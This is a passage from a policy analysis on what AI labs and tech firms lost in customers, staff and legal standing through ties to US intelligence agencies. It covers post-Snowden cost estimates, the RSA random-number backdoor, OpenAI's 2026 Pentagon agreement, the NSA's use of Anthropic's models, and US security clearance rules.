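Later that month *The Cost of PRISM Will Be Larger Than ITIF Projects*, a post by the market research firm Forrester, raised the figure to as much as $180 billion. It started with Castro's $35 billion and added $10 billion for American companies that would avoid American providers when storing data abroad. It then assumed that customers would come to distrust other governments too, which would cost cloud providers outside the United States another $35 billion and hosting and outsourcing firms there about $100 billion. The post is unclear about whether these last two amounts overlap, but the total reaches $180 billion only if they do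 not. Three quarters of the total would therefore have fallen on foreign firms because of spying by their own governments. The post calls the result a "scary picture but probably unrealistic".

*Government Spying Will Cost US Vendors Fewer Billions Than Initial Estimates* (Ferrara, 2015), a Forrester report based on a customer survey, put the three-year loss to American cloud, hosting and outsourcing vendors at $47 billion. The earlier estimate of $180 billion had included foreign firms. Its American portion was $45 billion, close to the new total, but all of that was in cloud services. The 2015 report attributed just over $500 million to cloud services and most of the rest to traditional outsourcers, which run clients' computer systems for them.

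Cloud providers lost relatively little business because many customers stayed and managed their own encryption. According to Forrester's *PRISM's Business Impact*, fewer than a third of non-American companies had moved data away from American partners. The revised cost figure is still an estimate based on a customer survey, and in mid-2015 it included spending that had yet to happen.

ITIF's *Beyond the USA Freedom Act* (2015) argued that the damage from the Snowden disclosures had spread from cloud computing to the whole technology industry and would probably far exceed $35 billion. It gave no new total and relied on examples, which can show that losses happened but not how common they were.

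### Lost contracts and falling orders

Birst, which sold business software over the internet, found that European companies did not want their data hosted in North America, so it had to work through a European partner to reach them. ITIF reported that a large German insurer dropped the American firm Salesforce, which was due to manage its customer database.

In June 2014 Germany's Interior Ministry announced that it would not renew Verizon's contract for the network connecting ministries in Berlin and Bonn, which Verizon had supplied since 2010. DW's *Germany dumps Verizon* (2014) quotes the ministry's statement, which referred to the ties revealed between foreign intelligence agencies and firms. Customers rarely explain their reasons so openly, and there is little doubt that the leaks contributed to this decision.

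A German ministry spokesman described the NSA link as only one of the reasons for dropping Verizon, according to Statewatch's *German government to drop Verizon over NSA spying fears*. Deutsche Telekom, which took over the work, already ran the government's most sensitive communications. The spokesman also complained that American law seemed to require Verizon to provide things to the NSA. The same law applies to every American telephone company, including any that has never volunteered to help the agency.

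The disclosures' effect on Cisco, which makes network equipment, is less clear. In November 2013 it reported that orders from its top five emerging markets had fallen 21 per cent in a quarter, with Russia down 30 per cent, Brazil 25 per cent, and China, India and Mexico 18 per cent each. Headline writers blamed the NSA. John Chambers, Cisco's chief executive, thought the leaks were a factor in China but not the main one across emerging markets. Alphr's *Cisco expects 10% sales dive over US spying* reported that his finance chief said it was hard to separate the effects of politics from those of the economy.

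The pattern of orders supports Chambers. Fortune's *Cisco may now be better at seeing the future than thriving* (2013) notes that orders from Europe rose slightly, although Europeans were among the angriest about the leaks. IBM's revenue from emerging markets also fell 9 per cent around the same time, mainly because of a change in Chinese economic policy. Some observers suspected China was retaliating for American limits on Huawei, a Chinese equipment maker. The leaks probably reduced Cisco's sales in China, but nobody can say by how much.

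### Cloud revenue and share prices

The big cloud firms' accounts show no sign of losses from the leaks. In April 2015 Amazon (2015) quoted its founder, Jeff Bezos, calling its cloud division a $5 billion business whose growth was accelerating. The division took in almost $8 billion in 2015, and its quarterly revenue was 69 to 82 per cent higher than a year before, according to Quartz's *Amazon Web Services is now an $8 billion-a-year cloud-computing machine* (2016). Forrester's figure of $500 million for the entire American cloud industry's losses over three years equals just over three weeks of Amazon's cloud sales at the 2015 rate. But these are worldwide sales, so they cannot show how much faster the business might have grown abroad without the leaks.

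European market shares provide a little evidence, because they compare American providers with local ones selling to the same customers. Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers' Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025) found that European providers' share of their home market fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent by 2022 and has changed little since. Amazon, Microsoft and Google now hold 70 per cent. The figures begin four years after the leaks, so they would not show a temporary dip, but they do rule out a lasting shift to European suppliers.

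Share prices offer a quicker test, since investors react to bad news within days. Sinanaj and colleagues searched five newspapers for reports between June 2013 and March 2014 that tied a listed company to NSA spying, and ended up with 27 events. For each company they used the previous 150 trading days to estimate how its shares normally moved with the market. The abnormal return on a given day is then

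abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return),

where α and β are the company's estimated intercept and its sensitivity to the market. If the news had no effect, abnormal returns should average zero. Over the day before the news and the day itself, they averaged −0.52 per cent in total. For a company worth $200 billion, that is about $1 billion. Prices began to recover the next day, and over all three days the loss was no longer statistically significant. The researchers suggest that investors may have been reassured by the companies' denials, which would mean that shareholders believed them more readily than the public did.

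Even this modest result is shaky. The 27 events fall on only 12 dates, with six companies in the news on 30 December 2013 alone, so they don't amount to 27 independent tests. The sample combines firms that supplied data with firms that the agencies spied on or whose products they had broken into, such as the Brazilian oil company Petrobras and the Chinese firm Huawei. Investors might worry about these firms for different reasons. The study also has no control group of unaffected competitors.

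### What ordinary users did

*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2014), the best-known study of users, compared Google search data for 282 terms in 11 countries before and after June 2013. People rated how sensitive each term was, including whether it might get the searcher into trouble with the government or embarrass them in front of a friend. Searches for the terms rated most likely to cause trouble with the government fell by roughly a tenth. *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on the statistics blog StatsChat, called the change small but definite and noted that it appeared in the United States but not elsewhere.

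Wikipedia readers seem to have been more cautious. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016) describes a study by the legal scholar Jon Penney, which found that visits to articles on privacy-sensitive topics dropped by nearly 30 per cent after the leaks.

People who avoided these topics did not necessarily do anything else to protect themselves. In *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden*, Sören Preibusch followed American users for 30 weeks using data from Microsoft's search engine Bing and web browsing and software records. Visits to pages about privacy rose 4 per cent in the first week and then fell below their old level. Use of Tor, a tool that hides a person's location and browsing, rose by up to 10 per cent for three weeks but remained very low. The birth of Prince George that July attracted far more searches than PRISM did. Preibusch also cites Facebook's report that people trusted it less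 but used it as often as before.

None of these studies measured revenue, and a person who skips one awkward search is still Google's customer. The users Preibusch followed were Americans, whereas Section 702 targets foreigners abroad. Still, self-censorship may matter more to a chatbot company than to a search company, because people tell chatbots about their health, work and marriages, and a user who holds back gets less out of the product.

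### The European court rulings

The legal consequences have outlasted the public's interest. European law allows companies to send personal data abroad only if it will be protected about as well as it is in Europe. For transfers to the United States, the European Commission relied on Safe Harbor, a scheme that American firms could join by promising to follow certain privacy principles. The PRISM reports prompted Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, to challenge the scheme, as Privacy International's *Technology giants implicated in PRISM surveillance system* recounts.

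The European Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbor in 2015 and its replacement, Privacy Shield, in 2020. Both times it objected to American surveillance practices and to how little Europeans could do about them, according to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025). After each ruling, companies had to rely on standard contract terms and assess for themselves whether American law made those terms ineffective. In 2023 the Irish regulator found Meta's contracts inadequate and fined the company €1.2 billion.

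In September 2025, the EU's General Court rejected a challenge by the French politician Philippe Latombe to the third scheme, the Data Privacy Framework. The court ruled on the substance without deciding whether he had the right to sue. *European General Court dismisses Latombe challenge, upholds EU-US Data Privacy Framework*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, says this could invite an appeal on the central question. Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025 to the court that struck down the first two schemes. *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe* (Nash, 2025) calls the framework politically fragile and vulnerable to shifts in Washington.

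European governments have also considered keeping American providers out of the most sensitive work. The Commission asked the EU's cybersecurity agency to reserve the highest level of a planned cloud certificate for firms with their headquarters and majority ownership in Europe (EUISS, 2025). Under such a rule, an American lab would not qualify even if it kept its data in Frankfurt.

Some of this pressure has little to do with Snowden. Castro quotes the head of Deutsche Telekom's IT services arm, who proposed a German or European cloud certificate in 2011 and said openly that it would help his company compete with American rivals. The leaks gave him and others a much better argument.

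A lab that wants European customers faces the same problems whether or not it accepts the NSA's help, because the court's objections are to American law.

### Google and the NSA in 2010

Google's case most resembles that of a lab asking for help. In January 2010 the company announced that hackers in China had broken into its systems and targeted the Gmail accounts of Chinese human-rights activists. Google acknowledged contacting the NSA because China was implicated, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US appeals court denies FOIA request for info on Google Aurora attack*. The Washington Post then reported that Google and the NSA had formed an alliance to protect the company from further attacks.

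The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, asked the NSA for its communications with Google, partly to learn whether the agency had played any part in Google's failure to routinely encrypt services such as Google Docs. The NSA replied that it worked "with a broad range of commercial partners and research associates" but would neither confirm nor deny a relationship with Google, according to the court opinion in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Agency*.

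EPIC sued and lost. In May 2012 a federal appeals court upheld the NSA's refusal under a law that lets the agency keep its organisation and functions secret. Judge Janice Rogers Brown also worried that companies might stop working with the agency if their relationships with it became public, according to JURIST's *Federal appeals court rejects NSA, Google disclosure request* (2012).

A judge thus assumed that companies dislike being seen with the NSA, though nobody seems to have measured whether the alliance lost Google any customers. The secrecy she defended spares a company some embarrassment at first, but it also means that when a rumour spreads, the agency will not confirm that the help was limited to, say, tracing an intrusion. Google was still free to describe the relationship itself, but the PRISM denials a year later showed how little people trust a company's word when nobody else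 can confirm it.

### RSA and the random-number generator

RSA's trouble was worse because it concerned the product itself. Encryption software uses random numbers to make its keys, and anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. The NSA had designed a random number generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, that depends on two fixed constants. Whoever chose them could have done so in a way that let them predict the generator's later output from a short stretch of earlier output. Researchers at Microsoft pointed this out in 2007. In September 2013 The New York Times reported, based on Snowden's documents, that the NSA had built a back door into the generator.

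That December, Menn (2013) reported for Reuters in *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer* that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a secret contract to make the generator the default in BSAFE, a toolkit that other companies used to build encryption into their products. Computerworld noted that the claim came from two unnamed sources familiar with the contract.

RSA "categorically" denied making a secret contract to put a "known flawed" generator in its toolkit. It said it had worked with the NSA openly, as a supplier and as a member of the security community, to strengthen security. RSA did not say whether it had taken the money, and its denial is consistent with having taken it in good faith. It is undisputed that the generator was the toolkit's default. RSA changed the default only after the US standards agency withdrew its support for the generator in September 2013,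 according to a blog post from CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre.

At least nine speakers, one of them a senior security engineer at Google, pulled out of RSA's 2014 conference in San Francisco. ASIS International's *RSA Executive Chairman Addresses NSA Allegations at Cyber Conference* (2014) shows that the boycott was small, since the conference normally drew more than 20,000 people. But the speakers were experts whose opinions of security products influence other buyers. No public figure shows how much RSA lost in sales. By then it was part of the much larger EMC, so only a very large loss would be visible in EMC's accounts.

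An AI lab that accepted technical advice from the NSA could face the same suspicion. The harm in the RSA case came from a piece of engineering that customers had trusted because an expert agency had designed it, although most people remember the money and the secrecy. If the NSA helped a lab design the protection around its model weights, outsiders would have reason to ask whether the agency had left itself a way in.

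### Whether encryption and transparency repaired trust

After 2013 companies encrypted far more of their traffic and stored data, and published more about government requests. In January 2014, after several had gone to the surveillance court, the Justice Department began letting companies report the number of national-security orders they received, in broad bands such as 0 to 999. That May, according to eWeek, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found major improvements in how companies told users about government requests and thought the leaks had probably caused them.

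Encryption did more to keep customers. More than 90 per cent of those Forrester surveyed said the leak had led to greater use of encryption. A customer who encrypts files before uploading them and keeps the key doesn't need to trust the cloud company, because a secret order to the company would yield only scrambled data. This may be why so few of those surveyed left. Their staying is weaker evidence that they trusted their suppliers again, since people who trust a supplier have less need to hide their files from it.

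Two surveys suggest that fear of government snooping in the cloud fell after the leaks. In November 2012, Lieberman Software, a security vendor, found that such fear discouraged 48 per cent of respondents from using the cloud. Capacity Media's *Telecoms in the post-Snowden era* reports that in March 2014 a third of IT security professionals said it kept their corporate data out of the cloud. The questions differed and the vendor had products to sell, so the drop may mean little.

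An AI lab's customers would have a harder time protecting themselves than a storage company's customers. A storage company can keep an encrypted file without reading it, but a model has to process the customer's words in readable form to answer them. Confidential computing could reduce this difference, but the customer would have to trust the chip and whoever designed the system. Transparency reports count legal orders, so they would not include a lab's voluntary briefings and red-team exercises. The lab and the agency would have to agree to publish those separately.

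Forrester's revised estimate of $47 billion is the most useful figure for American firms' total loss, if only because it rests on a survey of customers taken after they had had time to act. Forrester's 2013 post implies that the world market for IT services was worth around $700 billion a year, so the loss would be roughly 2 per cent of that market annually. Outsourcers and firms without a European base, such as Birst, bore most of the loss, while the largest cloud companies kept growing.

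Only part of even that modest sum would be an added cost to a lab that accepted the NSA's help. Germany's complaint about Verizon and the European court's rulings concerned American law, which already applies to the lab. A partnership would add the risk RSA ran, that customers would suspect the agency of having shaped the product. Neither the revenue figures nor the share-price study measures that risk.

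## How the public and staff reacted to AI labs' intelligence and defence work

After the Snowden leaks, analysts had to infer customers' reactions from surveys and share prices. When OpenAI signed an agreement with the US Defense Department in February 2026, firms that track phone apps could estimate how many people deleted ChatGPT each day. Staff at the labs also reacted publicly. In this case and the others below, the company was supplying a government or hiring a former spy chief, not getting help with its own security, so the reactions are only indirect evidence of what would happen to a lab that let the NSA test its defences.

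A lab that partners with an intelligence agency can lose customers, because anyone who suspects that the agency is reading their conversations can switch to a rival in minutes. Its staff can also protest, refuse to work on a project or leave. The best researchers can easily find work elsewhere, and some chose their employer for its stated principles.

### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted AI labs to let it use their models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the administration moved to cut the company off from military work. Hours later, on Friday 27 February, OpenAI agreed to supply its models for the department's classified systems. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly supported Anthropic's limits.

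The next day OpenAI published *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the administration's new name for the Defense Department. It listed three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. The models would run only in the cloud, behind OpenAI's own safety filters, and OpenAI engineers with security clearances would be involved. But the contract allowed use for "all lawful purposes". A clause on intelligence activities required the department to follow existing surveillance law when handling private information.

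Existing law leaves a large gap because agencies can buy Americans' location and browsing records from data brokers. Altman spent part of the weekend answering questions on X. He also asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, to rework the contract, according to Axios' *Scoop: OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal*. On Monday 2 March he told staff that OpenAI should not have rushed the deal, which had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

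The amendment announced that day bars the intentional use of OpenAI's system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through purchased data. OpenAI said the department had affirmed that intelligence agencies "like the NSA" would not use its services without a new agreement. Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, said the exclusion also covered the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*).

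The new wording does not protect OpenAI's users abroad, and it covers only deliberate surveillance. The promise about the NSA does not appear in the two contract clauses that OpenAI published, so outsiders have only the company's description of it. When Axios reported the changes, the two sides had not yet formally signed them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the surveillance language a significant improvement, but other lawyers doubted that anyone could enforce it.

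OpenAI had been moving closer to the intelligence agencies until then. In June 2025 Mulligan told a conference that she was working on a project with them, according to The Washington Times (2025). OpenAI said it made the March changes to clarify its principles. It did not explain why it singled out the NSA, but its managers presumably thought the agency's name would worry people more than the Pentagon's did.

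OpenAI reportedly accepted the White House's testing arrangement in August, but the NSA would still need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services under the Pentagon contract.

### What users did

The most detailed figures come from Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates app use. Lee (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* that nearly four times as many Americans removed ChatGPT on Saturday 28 February as on the day before. From Saturday to Tuesday, removals averaged about three times their level over the previous 30 days. One-star reviews in Apple's app store rose almost ninefold on Saturday and doubled again on Sunday.

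Sensor Tower did not publish the number of removals, so these multiples do not show what share of users left. The other measures moved much less. ChatGPT's US downloads rose 14 per cent on the Friday, then fell 13 per cent on the Saturday and another 5 per cent on the Sunday, which left them about 6 per cent below Thursday's level. Its daily US users fell 13 per cent on the Saturday but were only 2 per cent below the week before, so part of the fall was probably the normal weekend dip. US visits to its website were 17 per cent lower on the Sunday than a week earlier.

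Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, gained far more than ChatGPT lost. Its US downloads doubled in two days and overtook ChatGPT's for the first time on 2 March. Some of this growth had other causes. Claude had already climbed roughly 100 places in Apple's rankings since late January, and downloads of Google's Gemini, which was not involved in the dispute, also rose faster than usual that weekend. Claude's mobile audience was also only about one sixtieth the size of ChatGPT's, so a small number of people switching from ChatGPT could produce a large percentage gain.

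A boycott campaign called QuitGPT claimed 2.5 million participants, according to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*. That figure included people who had only pledged to stop using ChatGPT or shared news of the boycott. Even if all of them had left, ChatGPT would have lost less than 0.3 per cent of its 900 million weekly users. The campaign began before OpenAI's Pentagon deal. Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* dates it to early February.

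On 1 March, Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) called the long-term effect on Anthropic's business unclear. Futurism, citing Sensor Tower, later reported that ChatGPT removals were 413 per cent higher in March 2026 than a year earlier and 132 per cent higher in April. But OpenAI's weekly users grew from about 400 million in February 2025 to 900 million a year later, so removals would have more than doubled even if people had kept leaving at the same rate. April removals were about what that growth would produce, while March removals were more than twice as high. On this rough calculation, the surge in removals lasted about a month.

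ChatGPT's market share is harder to interpret because it was already falling before the deal. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) puts it at 38.7 per cent of daily users among the seven largest chatbot apps in March, down from almost 52 per cent six months earlier. That was the fourth monthly fall in a row. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* puts it at 42 per cent in February and 57 per cent the previous August. If the two sets of figures are comparable, ChatGPT lost about three points in March, compared with an average monthly loss of two and a half points before the deal. Apptopia attributes the decline to competition, and ChatGPT's downloads rose 8 per cent in March.

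Claude kept its gains. Its share of daily users rose from roughly 4 per cent in February to 10 per cent in March, and by late June Claude had 75 per cent more paying consumers than in January, according to The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026). Anthropic also released several popular products in those months, so the Pentagon dispute explains only part of the growth.

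OpenAI also kept adding customers despite the backlash, though it might have grown even faster without the agreement. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reported that milestone in July. In December, DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item relaying Bloomberg, gave figures of more than 1.2 billion weekly users and 100 million paying ones. OpenAI had counted 50 million individual subscribers in February, although the December figure for paying users may include business users.

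### What staff did

Employees began organising before OpenAI signed anything. By 27 February, more than 200 people at Google and OpenAI had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's limits, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* later reported more than 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google and only about 50 from OpenAI, which was at the centre of the row a day later. Fortune (2026) reported nearly 900 signatures by 10 March.

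OpenAI research scientist Aidan McLaughlin posted that he did not think the deal "was worth it". Other employees wanted independent lawyers to read the whole contract and explain it to worried colleagues. The amendment came three days after the deal, when both users and staff were complaining, so it is unclear which group influenced Altman more, though he apologised first in a message to employees.

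Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics operations at OpenAI, announced her resignation on 7 March. Oreskovic (2026) quotes her as saying that AI has an important role in national security, but she objected to surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and to weapons that could kill without human authorisation. OpenAI stressed that she was not a researcher and had not led all of its robotics work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026). Hers is the only departure that the press firmly tied to the military deal, though others may have left over it without saying so.

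Protests by Google's staff were much more effective in 2018 than in 2026. The company dropped Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, in 2018 after thousands of employees signed a petition and several resigned. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". About 600 employees signed a letter against the deal, a number that later grew to around a thousand, according to Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. This time the company told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military.

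A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. Layoffs across the industry had also reduced employees' leverage. Google could point out that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted similar terms, and resigning makes less sense if every large employer does the same work. A lab that accepted NSA security help alongside its rivals would have the same protection against resignations, but a lab that went first would not.

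### The Nakasone appointment and Microsoft's Israeli customer

In June 2024, General Paul Nakasone joined OpenAI's board, a few months after retiring as head of the NSA. The company put him on its safety and security committee and said he would help it understand how AI could strengthen cybersecurity. Edward Snowden responded on X, "do not ever trust OpenAI or its products". The appointment brought no visible loss of users. That August, OpenAI reported 200 million weekly users, twice as many as the previous November.

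Snowden's complaint was about Nakasone's former employer, the NSA. OpenAI had given Nakasone a security role, but that did not reassure people who already distrusted the agency. Some of their suspicion looks reasonable in hindsight. By mid-2025 OpenAI was planning work with the intelligence agencies, and The Washington Times described Nakasone as a facilitator between the spies and AI makers. There is no evidence that he arranged any of that work or gave the NSA access to anything. Still, a relationship that starts with protecting a lab can make it easier for the lab to sell to the agency later.

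In May 2025 Microsoft said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. In August The Guardian, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's counterpart of the NSA, had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. By then Microsoft staff had been protesting for months, and the company had fired several of them. In September its president, Brad Smith, announced that a new review had supported parts of the report and that Microsoft had cut off some cloud storage and AI services to the unit.

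Smith also said that Microsoft would keep protecting Israel from cyberattacks, so the company treated defending a state's networks as acceptable even while it withdrew tools from that state's eavesdroppers. A lab receiving security help would be the one protected, but it could publicly make the same distinction between cyber defence and eavesdropping.

### The NSA's use of Anthropic's models

On 19 April 2026 Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* reported that the NSA was using Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. Anthropic had given about 40 organisations access but named only 12, and the NSA was among the unnamed ones. In June the Financial Times reported that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. The NSA was using the model "for offensive cyber operations", according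 to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*.

Press accounts describe nothing like the ChatGPT boycott in response to a claim that Anthropic had sent engineers to the NSA, although many of its new customers had arrived after it stood up to the Pentagon. CPO Magazine's *Inside Source Claims Anthropic Has Sent Mythos AI Engineers to NSA* mentions critics who disliked even the appearance of Anthropic taking part in American cyber operations after that stand. It also quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who saw nothing unusual in cleared contractors working beside government operators.

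Anthropic had never ruled out spying on foreign governments. Its limits covered domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, so the NSA's work did not obviously break them. The story was also harder to follow than OpenAI's. OpenAI had signed with the Pentagon on the same day the government punished Anthropic, whereas the reports about Anthropic came from anonymous sources and gave few details. Subscriber figures from late June came too soon to show how customers responded to the Financial Times report.

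The April report does not seem to have deterred institutions abroad. Anthropic later expanded the Mythos programme from 40 to 150 participants, including organisations in EU countries, Japan, South Korea and India, as well as the EU's cybersecurity agency. These institutions had a strong reason to overlook the NSA connection, because few other tools were as good at finding software flaws.

### Whether the public would see the difference

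Critics of these deals usually objected to specific uses of AI. The staff letter named mass surveillance and killing without human oversight, and Kalinowski objected to much the same things. The many users who moved to Claude were rewarding a company that already held a Pentagon contract and wanted to keep it if the military accepted two limits, so most of them can't have opposed all defence work. They would have little reason to object to an NSA exercise to protect model weights from Chinese hackers, and a lab could explain the exercise's purpose in a sentence.

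Users deleted the ChatGPT app over OpenAI's Pentagon agreement, even though it hardly affected them and did not give the Pentagon access to ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Some may have objected on principle, and they might not oppose a security partnership. Others may have reacted to the mere idea of OpenAI working with the military, and they could react the same way to a headline like "OpenAI lets the NSA into its network". We can't tell from their reviews and app removals which motive was more common.

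Security help could also alarm users for a better reason than the Pentagon deal did, because a red team might come across their conversations, while a soldier using a separate copy of the model would not. A lab could put conversations off limits and let an independent auditor check the testers' logs. It would have to explain all this to people who, after the PRISM denials, have some reason to doubt carefully worded statements about access.

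Staff are more likely than customers to notice the difference, because many understand the threat to model weights and can ask questions internally. Engineers who object to military targeting may still welcome help against intruders. But staff will also know more about what the testers could see, and those who work on privacy may be the hardest to convince. A lab could settle some of these doubts before the first test by letting an independent lawyer review the agreement, as OpenAI's staff requested.

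The reaction to ordinary security help, such as threat briefings, would therefore probably be weaker than in these cases, which are less useful for predicting the reaction to long red-team exercises. Even the OpenAI case, the worst of them for an AI lab, led to about a month of unusual losses. An equally strong reaction to security help would be unpleasant for a lab but would not threaten its business.

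### Whether secrecy makes it worse

Keeping a partnership quiet might avoid the reaction altogether. Let D be the customers and staff a lab would lose by announcing the partnership, L the loss if reporters uncovered a secret one, and p the chance that they would. Secrecy has the smaller expected loss only if p × L < D.

A security partnership between one of the largest labs and an intelligence agency would probably become public. Reporters learned of the NSA's access to Mythos within weeks of the model's limited release, and by June they had learned of the engineers inside the agency. A single threat briefing might stay secret, but a long test of a lab's network involves dozens of people on each side.

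The reaction can also be worse when a secret deal is exposed. A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the company had made its Pentagon deal "in the dark" and that many colleagues did not know about it, and was angry partly about the secrecy itself. Microsoft had to reverse its earlier assurances. OpenAI, by contrast, had published part of its contract, so critics could point to a particular gap and the company could fix it within days. A lab whose secret arrangement leaks cannot respond this way unless the agency agrees to publish the terms, and the NSA has refused even to confirm such relationships in the past.

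L is not always larger than D. Google's deal attracted less scrutiny than OpenAI's, although outside experts thought Google's terms were weaker. Some employees had not heard of the protest letter because nobody discussed the deal internally, and the timing also helped because most of the anger had already been directed at OpenAI. Anthropic also suffered little visible harm when its NSA work leaked. L is probably larger than D when a company has denied the relationship or promised the opposite, which a lab with a reputation for protecting its users is more likely to have done.

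For most security help, a lab would do better to announce the arrangement and its limits at the start and keep only the technical findings secret. This has an immediate downside, but it leaves reporters with less to reveal.

### Whether government trust wins customers

A close relationship with the government could also bring a lab more customers. Federal agencies need approved suppliers, and Defense One reported that OpenAI's latest models became available to them in August 2026 through a service that had passed the government's cloud security review. A bank or hospital choosing between chatbots might reasonably trust one more if expert government testers had tried to break into it.

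The 2026 sales figures offer little support for this. OpenAI missed several monthly sales targets after Anthropic gained ground among businesses and programmers, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal. Anthropic was winning these customers while the Pentagon was calling it a security risk. Businesses seem to have cared more about the product's coding ability than about the Pentagon's view of the company.

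Customers who ignore the government's disapproval of a lab may also ignore the lab's help to the government. Consumers largely did so after the first few weeks. Business Ghana's *Claude subscriptions are rising*, a repost of a TechCrunch article, cites card-payment data showing that OpenAI was still gaining paid subscribers rapidly after the backlash. A lab worried about its reputation has more reason to fear a few bad weeks and the loss of particular researchers than a lasting fall in sales.

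## How clearances and citizenship rules limit who can take part

The rules on who may see classified information apply for as long as a lab works with an intelligence agency. Some of the people who know the lab's systems best could not attend a classified briefing because they are not American citizens.

### Getting and keeping a clearance

A federal agency or an approved contractor has to sponsor any application for an American security clearance, according to USFCR's *Security Clearance Levels Explained*. An engineer at a lab can therefore get a clearance only if the lab has government approval to handle secrets and the engineer's job requires access to them.

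Executive Order 12968 limits clearances to US citizens, so even permanent residents do not qualify, according to the law firm Tully Legal. If a project needs a foreigner's rare skills, the government can issue a limited access authorisation instead. This goes no higher than Secret, the middle of the three clearance levels, and ends with the project, according to *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* by the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which carries out most of the government's background checks. ClearanceJobs' *Security clearances for non-U.S. citizens* adds that the government must generally show that nobody with a clearance is available. Federal rules also exclude intelligence reports from these authorisations, so a foreign engineer could not use one to read reports about hackers targeting the lab.

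A citizen fills in a long questionnaire about past homes, jobs, debts, foreign relatives and travel. DCSA investigators check the answers against records and, for Top Secret clearances, interview people who know the applicant. Adjudicators then decide whether anything in the file, such as heavy debts or close ties to a hostile country, makes the applicant too great a risk.

DCSA presented its latest waiting times for contractors' staff at a meeting on 2 September 2026, according to ExecutiveGov. ClearanceJobs gives the average number of days for each stage:

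| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the case | 21 | 20 |
| Investigation | 59 | 97 |
| Decision | 117 | 126 |
| Total | 197 | 243 |

At that pace, an engineer whom a lab put forward for Top Secret on 1 March would get a decision at the end of October. DCSA's averages now cover all cases instead of only the fastest 90 per cent, so they don't show how much the wait has changed. Congress's audit office, GAO, found that initial Top Secret clearances took longer and longer between fiscal years 2022 and 2025. However, *What DCSA Actually Does*, a guide for employers, cites a December 2025 GAO review that found 86 per cent of agencies' data on vetting times inaccurate.

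DCSA's backlog of investigations rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 in the quarter to June, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*. The council estimates that about 80 per cent of workers start their jobs on a preliminary decision, before the full check ends. However, only about half of the agencies had supplied data in the previous quarter, and the estimate includes low-risk jobs with no access to secrets, so an engineer who needs a Top Secret clearance may not be able to start as quickly.

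A Top Secret clearance alone does not give someone access to the most closely held intelligence. An agency must also nominate the person, and contractors complained in March 2026 that the nomination process had been inefficient for more than a year, according to NISPPAC (2026), the government's advisory committee on contractors' security. Phones aren't allowed in the secure rooms where people read this intelligence. Building such a room is expensive, but the committee heard about a service that lets small contractors and universities do classified work on a provider's systems.

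After the background check, DCSA monitors criminal, financial and terrorism records for signs of trouble among nearly a million contractor employees. An unresolved alert can stop someone from moving to a new project, and contractors said at the September meeting that they could not reliably predict how long alerts would take to resolve. Cleared people must also report foreign travel and close relationships with foreign citizens, which at an AI lab could include friendships with colleagues.

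People who receive a clearance promise secrecy for life. Those with access to sensitive intelligence must also submit related writing for review before they publish it. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take the profits from a book by Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had skipped this review, although the government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book contained no classified information. An engineer who joined a few threat briefings might never write anything that needs review, but would have to consider whether each paper on security did.

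### Where the labs' researchers come from

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* confirms that the share of each frontier lab's staff who are not US citizens is not public, and the available data mostly describe where researchers were born or studied.

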